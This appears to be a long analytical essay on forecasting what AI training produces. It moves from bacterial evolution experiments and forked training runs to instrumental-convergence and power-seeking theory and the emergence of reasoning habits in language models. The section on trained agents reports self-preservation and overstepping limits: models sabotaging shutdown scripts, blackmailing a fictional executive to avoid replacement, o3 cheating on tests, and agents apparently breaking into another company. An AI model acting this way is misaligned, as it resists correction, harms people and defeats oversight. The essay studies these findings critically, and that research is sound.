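The delay had two likely explanations. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. Restarting the population from different frozen samples can distinguish between them. Citrate use should evolve equally often from every starting point if the first explanation is right, and more often from later samples if the second is.

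Blount describes three sets of replays:

| Method | Replays | Replays or mutants that grew on citrate |
|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 |
| Cells left on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 |
| A larger version of the plate test, lasting 45 days | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successes came from the 2,360 replays that started at generation 20,000 or later, and none from the 852 that started earlier. The largest of the three sets of replays was inconclusive by itself ($p = 0.08$). When Blount combined all three, the probability of such a strong trend towards later samples was below 1 in 10,000 if the starting point made no difference. An unrelated mutation arose at the same rate in the later bacteria as in the ancestor, so a generally higher mutation rate does not explain the trend.

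Earlier mutations had therefore made citrate use more likely, but fewer than one replay in 100 succeeded even from the later starting points.

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested why the other bacteria had not evolved the ability to grow on citrate. They inserted the mutation that first allowed this growth, which switches on a transporter gene in the presence of oxygen, into older strains. It gave the original ancestor a barely measurable fitness advantage of about 1%. It harmed 11 of 23 strains from later in the experiment, reducing the fitness of five of those 11 by more than 20%. In the strain where the ability eventually became established, it gave an advantage of about 2%.

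Leon and colleagues conclude that competition at first kept the bacteria from evolving the ability to use citrate. Mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more, so bacteria that were slightly better at using citrate would have died out before they could improve further. Some strains then acquired mutations that made citrate use harmful. The ability could survive only after progress on glucose had slowed, and only in a lineage where using citrate was still helpful.

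Something similar could happen to a learning agent. Seekers in hide-and-seek may have ridden boxes by accident long before surfing became established, and lost the habit because improving their use of ramps brought more reward. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the first clumsy version of a skill would bring more reward than whatever else the agent could be learning at the time.

Researchers still dispute how much the citrate case reveals about contingency. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have obtained further citrate-using mutants, but only through prolonged and intense selection for that ability. Minnich and Hovde, who defend a different reading of the experiment, note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that none of the other populations has gained the ability in another 20 years. These findings are compatible,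 because direct selection can produce an ability that is very unlikely to appear when selection mostly rewards something else. An evaluator who trains an agent directly on a probe task would therefore learn whether the agent can acquire the ability, but not how likely open-ended training is to produce it.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

The citrate replays showed that one outcome depended on a population's earlier evolution. In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues measured how much earlier evolution mattered for a trait that every population has. According to Blount and colleagues, Travisano's team took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

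The final fitness of copy $j$ of founder $i$ can be written as

$$w_{ij} = \mu + h_i + c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all 36 populations. Adaptation is the rise in this average during the experiment. History is the variation in $h_i$, the differences between founders. Chance is the variation in $c_{ij}$, the differences between copies of the same founder, which cannot come from history because the copies share the same past.

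For example, suppose one founder starts with a fitness of 0.70 on maltose and another with 1.10. The first founder's copies finish at 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22, and the second's at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.25. Average fitness rises from 0.90 to about 1.22, and the gap between the two groups' averages shrinks from 0.40 to 0.03. Adaptation has removed most of the difference due to history, and chance has produced only small differences among copies of the same founder.

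These numbers are invented, but the real bacteria followed the same pattern. The founders differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants rapidly converged in fitness. Travisano and colleagues also measured cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, and found that history and chance affected it more than they affected fitness. This suggests that the traits most closely tied to reward are the easiest to forecast.

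In this experiment, "history" means the differences among the founders. The founders all descended from one clone, so these differences had arisen by chance during the first 2,000 generations. Whether an accidental difference counts as chance or as history therefore depends on which generation the researchers choose as the starting point.

Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, applied the same division between chance, history and adaptation to digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs. They let populations adapt to one environment and then moved clones to another. When the new environment was very different, adaptation mattered most and history less. When it was similar, the organisms adapted more slowly and history mattered more. This is probably because a very different environment leaves more room for improvement,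 which outweighs the differences the organisms started with.

Particular abilities depended more on a population's history than overall fitness did. The organisms could earn rewards by performing computations, and populations quickly lost the computations that the new environment did not reward, as was easy to forecast. But populations that had developed few computational "genes" in their first environment couldn't acquire them in the second. Knowing what the new environment rewarded was therefore not enough to forecast whether such a population would gain the ability.

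### Forking a training run

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar experiment for open-ended AI. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, save its state, and continue it in several copies with different random seeds. The copies have the same history up to the save, so any differences between them must come from chance events afterward.

This would give a competence a measurable degree of predictability. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the copies would acquire it by some deadline. The best forecaster who knows the run up to the fork, but not the accidents that follow, has an expected loss of

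$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

This uncertainty is zero if all the copies acquire the competence or none do, and 1 bit if half of them do. Only more information can reduce it, so measuring it lets us distinguish an unpredictable outcome from a bad forecast.

If a hide-and-seek run were forked into 20 copies just after seekers learned to use ramps, the hiders might learn to pull the ramps into their fort in ten copies, lock them far away in eight, and do neither in two. If these proportions match the true probabilities, the best forecast of whether hiders will put the ramps out of reach has an expected log loss of 0.47 bits, compared with 1.36 bits for the best forecast of which of the three outcomes will occur.

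The wider class had to be at least as easy to predict, so researchers would need a control, such as an arena with walls too high to see over from a ramp. If hiders still moved the ramps away in 18 of 20 copies, the high rate would not show that they were responding to a threat.

Forking the training run at different points would show when an outcome became likely. If three of 20 copies learned to surf when forked at 110 million games, and 17 did when forked at 350 million, researchers could look for what changed in between, as Blount did with the frozen bacteria. The copies would all need the same amount of further training, or the later ones might do better because they had trained for longer in total.

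Such estimates require many copies. At the usual 95% confidence level, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and one success out of 12 is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 38%. With only three runs, as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, three successes would be compatible with a rate as low as 29%.

Those runs, and the larger sets in *AutoDIME*, resemble Lenski's 12 flasks more than the citrate replays. They help estimate how often a stage appears when training starts from the beginning, but not at what point in training it became likely. When Ecoffet and colleagues made their proposal in 2020, they knew of early work on chance and contingency in evolutionary algorithms, including Wagenaar and Adami's, but none that addressed safety or used recent open-ended methods.

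### What bacteria can't settle about agents

Lenski's populations all descend from one clone, which makes them more likely to evolve in the same way. Blount and colleagues find that outcomes tend to repeat more often in experiments with a single founder than in those with different founders, and more often among close relatives in nature. Blount also cites an experiment by Gabriel Yedid and Graham Bell in which digital organisms with no previous history reached many different end states, even in a very simple environment. As they accumulated history, their range of outcomes narrowed.

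Which program becomes the ancestor can matter as much as what happens to its descendants. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), any self-copying program could become the ancestor of digital life, but in most populations the ancestor was one of only three programs or a close relative of one. If self-copying programs had been rarer, whichever appeared first would have determined what could evolve later.

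Copies of a forked training run share a network design and learning algorithm as well as a starting point, so their agreement shows how predictable a competence is for that learner. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did not progress beyond ramp use when the researchers restricted the information given to the value function. A hundred copies of that restricted run might all have stopped at the same point, which would have given a misleading forecast for the standard learner. Researchers could guard against this by repeating the forks with several kinds of learner, much as biologists start populations from different strains.

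The flasks are also unusually simple environments. Lenski kept the glucose low partly to prevent the bacteria from evolving complicated ways of living off one another. One population evolved such a relationship anyway, splitting into a type that grows faster on glucose and a type that scavenges from the first type's dead cells. Blount and colleagues expect more divergence where there are several resources or separate places to live, and open-ended training is designed to include such variety. But variety does not always make outcomes less repeatable. Hide-and-seek agents reached more of the stages in varied arenas.

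Repeatability also depends on how finely researchers describe a trait. The website for Lenski's experiment, the LTEE, suggests that the similar rise in fitness is perhaps unsurprising, because fitness combines the effects of the underlying changes rather than separating them. At least three genes changed in all 12 populations, but the exact mutations were rarely the same. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* similarly reports that the viruses' history affected their genes but not the traits the experimenters measured. Orgogozo (2015) argues in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* that some predictability can emerge at higher levels even though individual mutations are unpredictable.

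These results support forecasting competences instead of strategies, but they don't show which competences to forecast. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both find grubs inside wood and pull them out, woodpeckers with their beaks and tongues and aye-ayes with their teeth and a long finger. This counts as one outcome if the forecast is about the task, and as two if it is about the method.

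A description can also be too coarse to reveal differences that matter later. After 2,000 generations, Lenski's populations had improved by similar amounts on glucose, but their changes in fitness on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much. Agents from forked runs could likewise earn nearly the same score in training and behave very differently in other environments. To detect such differences, researchers would have to give every agent the same probe tasks outside the training environment.

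## Instrumental goals: predictions made from theory alone

Rerunning a training process shows which outcomes repeat, but someone has to build the process first. The best-known forecasts about advanced AI came from theory, years before any system existed to check them against. They concern instrumental goals, which are things like resources, information or staying switched on that help with many final goals. If nearly every final goal gives an agent a reason to seek these things, a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's final goal can still predict that it will seek them.

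### Two forecasts without a final goal

The earlier forecast is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which was published in a conference volume in 2008. It describes several "drives", which Omohundro defines as tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

The argument applies to any system that has a goal, whatever that goal is, and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as its example. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. Better algorithms would improve all its later games, so it will try to improve itself. Changing its goal would stop its future self from trying to win at chess, so it will protect that goal. More matter, energy and computing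 time would also help it win, so it will try to get them, without concern for whom it harms.

Omohundro also expected such systems to become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome. A system that can inspect its own program would look for weaknesses that cause these losses and remove them.

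The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the forecast more cautiously. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five, with exceptions:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
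|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can keep working towards a future goal | A copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | Its future self will work for its present goal | Changing the goal would win the trust of others |
| Better reasoning and more information | It makes better decisions | Good advice is available, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it brings in |
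| Resources | Almost any project can use them | Rivals already hold them |

Bostrom expects weaker pressure towards perfect rationality than Omohundro does, because an agent loses little from its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone who exploits them.

Bostrom also writes that we can predict that an agent will pursue these instrumental goals, but not the specific actions it will take, because it may think of plans that do not occur to us.

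Both papers are recorded forecasts, but neither would be easy to prove wrong, because they give no dates or rates. If a system doesn't resist shutdown, a defender can also say that it isn't advanced enough or that its designers counteracted the drive. In the blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. This is a good objection to the example, since an ordinary chess program can only choose chess moves, and none of them can prevent anyone from switching it off. The forecast therefore also requires that the agent can influence whether it is switched off and has learned how being switched off affects its goal.

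### A fork with one end state on one side and three on the other

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the forecast for simplified environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see everything relevant and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

Suppose a robot can either stop and be switched off forever, or continue to a corridor with three rooms and stay in any one of them forever. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state matters.

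Rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them, being switched off gets the 9, so stopping is the best action. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 9, so the robot should continue. Continuing is therefore optimal for three-quarters of the assignments, and the same is true for any four different numbers.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose stopping is best under some assignment. If the reward for being switched off is swapped with the reward for one particular room, that room now has the highest reward, so continuing is best. This swap turns each assignment that favours stopping into a different one that favours continuing, so at least half of all assignments must favour continuing or leave the robot indifferent. Turner and colleagues proved this bound of one half. With three rooms there are three such swaps, so three times as many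 assignments favour continuing. The follow-up paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound to three-quarters for a small environment of this kind.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there. For an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present, this comes to

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\text{highest average reward reachable from } s\big],$$

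where the average is over possible reward functions $R$. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of $k$ end states has an expected reward of $k/(k+1)$. The robot's power is then 1/2 when it is off and 3/4 in the corridor.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The environment must be symmetrical in the right way. Some relabelling of states has to turn the options behind one action into a subset of the options behind the other, and the two sets must not overlap.
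- For results about end states, the agent must care about the long run. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare being off with being in the corridor, and would stop for half of all assignments.
- The agent must follow an optimal policy, which means that it always makes the best possible choice for its reward function.

Even then, the best action does not always lead to more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to the state with more power is a detour, and it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

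In their Pac-Man example, the game ends on a single final screen when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score. The same reasoning applies to any agent that can be permanently shut down.

A result about "most reward functions" can be used as a forecast only if the agent's reward resembles a random draw from the functions counted. Suppose a forecaster gives the robot a 75% chance of continuing, and a rival gives it 50%. If rewards are assigned at random, the forecaster scores about 0.19 bits per robot higher than the rival on average. If designers give the highest reward to being switched off in half of all robots, the forecaster scores about 0.21 bits per robot lower. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that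 designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### What a general agent has to know

An optimal robot avoids the off state because its policy already accounts for where each action leads. A trained agent has to learn where its actions lead, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent with sufficiently general abilities must have done so.

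Generality here is defined by the goals an agent can achieve. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the drill, then return", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals. An agent qualifies as general if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. With $\delta=0.1$, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

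A world model here is a set of estimates $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state will lead to some other state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can calculate such estimates, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and watch which one it pursues. Suppose a button sometimes lights a lamp, and the agent can succeed either by having the lamp light at most $k$ times in 100 presses or by having it light more than $k$ times. A competent agent will pick the more likely option. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ is around 30, we can infer that the lamp lights about 30% of the time.

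For an event with a true probability of one half, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | Succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent | Succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The error bound of 0.71 is useless, because guessing one half for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. But even an agent that usually fails must have learned a fairly accurate model if it sometimes achieves goals with a thousand steps. An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action doesn't need to have learned a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any information about these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the choices were perfect.

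They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as in the bound. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem lets us forecast a competence. If training produces an agent that can achieve many long goals, the agent's behaviour will contain detailed information about how its world works. We can't infer from this which goals the agent will pursue or what strategy it will use to achieve them. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also covers only agents that can see everything relevant, which the hide-and-seek agents and AdA cannot.

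It doesn't quite supply what the power-seeking argument needs either. Its bound on the agent's error is loose for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to shutdown, an agent that is 90% as good as possible at goals of depth 101 could misjudge that chance by 1.5 percentage points, and so might treat it as zero. Richens and colleagues also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent shutdown. So we can't simply combine the two theorems to show that general agents will understand and avoid permanent shutdown.

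### Do random goals favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts Bostrom's premise that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, and asks what the agent would choose if its desires were random. Gallow assigns each possible outcome a random value, independent of the others and equally likely to fall above or below the same average. Gallow proves that, given any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, if its only choice is whether to seize a power station or leave it alone, there is a 50% chance that it prefers to seize it.

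In more complicated decisions, biases appear, including one that favours actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, while two others each have two possible outcomes, decided by a coin toss. A coin-toss action is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averaging two random values usually gives a less extreme result, so the certain action is more often the best than either of the others. If the values follow a bell curve, it is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. A risky bid for power leaves much to chance, so this bias often makes it less likely to be the best action.

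Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that leave more choices for later. The latter agrees with Turner and colleagues' result, since the robot that continues still has three rooms to choose from. But Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

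The weakest assumption is that the values of similar outcomes are unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them almost exactly as much as a world with a million and one, and much more than a world with none. Steel and electricity would help it in nearly every situation. Goals that can be stated simply often have this structure, and agents with such goals would favour resources far more often than agents with random desires. Gallow replied to critics that the paper uses the most natural distribution of desires, and asked anyone who objects to say which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair challenge, because a forecast about "most goals" means little until someone specifies how to count them.

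Other objections concern particular steps. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the prediction that rational agents will preserve their goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement. If this is right, rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Training might still favour agents that do, because an agent that repeatedly abandons long tasks earns less reward. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts of promotion don't support the thesis's dangerous versions.

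### Useful goals and goals worth any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points to a gap in Bostrom's wording between the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals and the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds no formal or informal argument that establishes this claim.

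This objection does little to weaken the milder forecast that agents will often seek useful resources, but it shows that a forecaster has to say how much they will seek and how far they will sacrifice their other goals to get it. Bostrom answers that an agent with a simple final goal has no other goals to hold it back, and that extra resources remain worth having as long as they are easy to get. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had counted correctly.

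Thorstad doubts that future agents will have such crude goals, partly because language models already understand human values fairly well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Such an answer is weak evidence of how a model will act. OpenAI's o3 often cheated in METR's tests, even though it could tell, when asked, that users wouldn't want it to.

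### From optimal policies to trained ones

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, is also its most severe critic. The original paper warned that trained policies are rarely optimal and that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language explanation of the theorem, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

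Turner's reason is that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network after each action. The resulting agent may have habits or goals that earned reward in the past, yet not pursue reward itself. In the robot example, we could no longer infer what the robot would do from the numbers assigned to the rooms.

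*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a later essay by Turner, adds that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training will find. It quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. Almost none of the functions that fit the training examples give the right answers to new sums, so someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail on them. Trained networks succeed, and counting functions leaves out how strongly training favours some solutions over others. Turner now describes both power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

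One reply is that agents needn't be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience. It finds that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as their goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes. It also finds that being retargetable is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. If the robot failed to work out a plan 30% of the time and stopped in those cases, it would still continue in $0.7\times0.75\approx53\%$ of all cases. This answers the objection about optimality but not the one about counting, since we still don't know which settings training will produce.

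Another reply is that Turner's essay is mainly about language models that learn from text and then receive light further training. A reader asked about agents trained for a very long time in rich environments and rewarded for outcomes, until they learn to pursue goals in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency, though the results would not necessarily be disastrous. Open-ended training is much closer to what the reader described than to the training Turner was defending.

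An agent could also learn instrumental goals from its reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. If designers reward a trading agent for holding cash because cash is useful, the agent may learn to hoard it. A forecaster could predict that behaviour from the reward function without any theorem about power-seeking.

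### What trained agents do

Agents that have never seen human text provide the cleanest evidence that training can produce instrumental behaviour. Turner and colleagues mention Atari games, where staying alive helps an agent finish the game and also helps an agent that is rewarded only for curiosity. In hide-and-seek, the hiders got no reward for controlling objects, but they learned to lock up the ramps and later every spare box. This modestly supports the forecast about resources. But in *AutoDIME*, the choice of starting layouts strongly affected how often hiders learned to defend against ramps, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom tried to model such effects of training.

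Evidence about language models comes mostly from staged tests. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

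The behaviour fits Omohundro's prediction, since a model that has been shut down can't finish its problems. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been instructed both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that some other models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, up to 97% of the time in some conditions. The rates varied with the wording of the instructions, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

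Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

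These percentages measure how models respond to scenarios designed to provoke them, not how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face wasn't staged in this way. OpenAI's agents apparently carried it out mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. Information is on Bostrom's list, and nobody had asked the agents to get it by breaking into another company. But we can't estimate a rate from one incident, and the evaluation was itself a test of hacking.

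A language model's resistance to shutdown has at least three possible explanations. Training may have rewarded the model for overcoming obstacles to finishing a task. The scenario may have suggested the behaviour, or given instructions that seemed to require it. Or the model may be imitating human text, which is full of people who fight for their lives and fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. That text probably includes Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, so the forecast may have helped cause some of the behaviour it describes. Bostrom listed inheritance from humans as a separate basis for prediction, but he had copies of human brains in mind. He cautioned that such copies might keep some human motives, but that these could easily become corrupted. If language models resist shutdown because they imitate human text, their behaviour matches the prediction but doesn't confirm the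 theory behind it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying what an agent would lose by being shut down. An agent that resists only because it needs to finish its work should stop resisting if the shutdown comes after the last problem, or if another agent will complete the rest equally well. An agent that imitates a frightened person might resist anyway. Testing saved versions of one model before and after reinforcement learning would show how much that training added to the resistance, provided the instructions made the order of priority clear. Training agents from scratch in a world with an off switch would remove the influence of human text. If these agents disabled the switch only when it would interrupt a rewarded task, across many different tasks, the result would support Omohundro's prediction much more strongly than a model's blackmail of a fictional executive does.

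## Reasoning habits in language models: whether and when they appear

Training on human text makes it hard to tell why a language model resists shutdown, but it also lets forecasters test the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. A hide-and-seek agent starts with random weights, so before training a forecaster can examine only its environment and learning algorithm. A language model has already learned from proofs, puzzles and programs, so a forecaster can give it problems and see whether it ever checks its work or abandons a bad idea.

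### Rewarding the answer and ignoring the method

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems starts with a base model, a network trained only to predict text. The model attempts a maths or programming problem, and a program checks the result. The answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, regardless of how the model reached it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model made 16 attempts. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

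$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its $A_i$ is about 3.9 and each of the others has an $A_i$ of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. As with reward hacks, training can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced one, and at a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 600 contains a correct attempt. This training therefore mostly strengthens things the model already does occasionally.

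R1-Zero trained on a fixed collection of questions, so its training wasn't open-ended in the strict sense. But nobody specified how it should solve them, and it developed its own ways of working.

### Longer answers and the word "wait"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from its base model, without first training it on worked solutions. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for using the correct format, with the reasoning between a pair of markers and the answer after it. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

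The model's responses grew steadily longer and more often included checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches. Three people listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. One response from an intermediate version of the model stopped mid-equation, continued with "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and then went back over the problem.

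DeepSeek's researchers hypothesised that human examples might limit a model's exploration, and that training without them would better encourage new kinds of reasoning. They recorded this forecast but didn't specify a habit, rate or date. They also called the episode an aha moment for themselves, which suggests that they hadn't expected it in that form.

A forecaster could have used the reward to make a more specific prediction. Checking a calculation catches some errors, so attempts that include a check should succeed more often, and training should make checks more common. Checks also add length, which the reward did not penalise, so responses should grow. The same reasoning accounts for a less welcome habit, R1-Zero's tendency to sometimes mix English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. Its base model had learned both languages, and the reward did not depend on which one it used. DeepSeek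 later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

The word counts are weaker evidence of reflection than they look. Longer responses contain more of most words, so a fivefold rise in the count would mean no change in the rate if responses had also become five times as long. The list also includes "but" and "however", which often appear without any reflection.

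The timing is also ambiguous. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore have contributed to the spikes. A second run at the original limit would have helped separate its effect from that of continued training.

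*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that the same approach did not produce R1-like reasoning in other models, which had already learned to follow instructions. Their accuracy improved, but their responses stayed short and trivial. When the researchers rewarded length directly, the responses grew much longer but accuracy hardly changed, so a forecaster who took length as the sign of reasoning would have been misled.

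### Four habits and two small models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied whether what models do before training could explain why the same training helps some much more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$.

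Two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, started with similar, low scores and received exactly the same training for 250 steps. From about step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues then had another language model search the two models' responses for four habits:

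- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Setting subgoals:** breaking the problem into steps.
- **Working backwards:** starting from the target and asking what could produce it.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four reasoning habits far more often than Llama did. Size alone didn't close the gap, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed these habits more often than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

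Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, and the researchers compared them after seeing which one improved. They got stronger evidence by giving Llama, the weaker model, a small amount of extra training on Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and then repeating the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

In control experiments, solutions with the reasoning removed, or replaced by meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers. Llama was therefore not simply learning correct solutions, though it might still have learned something about the game from the examples.

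In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues left Countdown out of the extra training. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the pages displayed the habits, and had a model rewrite both groups in the same format. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of the habit-rich text went on to match Qwen at Countdown, while Llama trained on the same amount of habit-poor text improved little.

### Why a habit in the base model is a usable predictor

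A simple model shows what reinforcement learning does to a habit. Suppose an attempt includes backtracking with probability $q$, and succeeds with probability $s_1$ if it does and $s_0$ if it doesn't. If each round of training made the model imitate its successful attempts, the new probability $q'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

If 10% of a model's attempts include backtracking, and backtracking raises the success rate from 5% to 20%, training on the successful attempts increases the share that include it to 31% after one round and 64% after two. The same process gradually eliminates habits that lower the success rate, but it can't reinforce a useful habit that never appears in the attempts.

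Real training is noisier and moves in smaller steps than this simplified model, but the model gives forecasters two quantities they can measure in advance: how often the base model shows a habit, and how much more often it succeeds when it does. Forecasters have no comparable measurements for an agent that starts from random weights. The forecast would be wrong if a language model that often showed these habits did not improve, or if one without them did.

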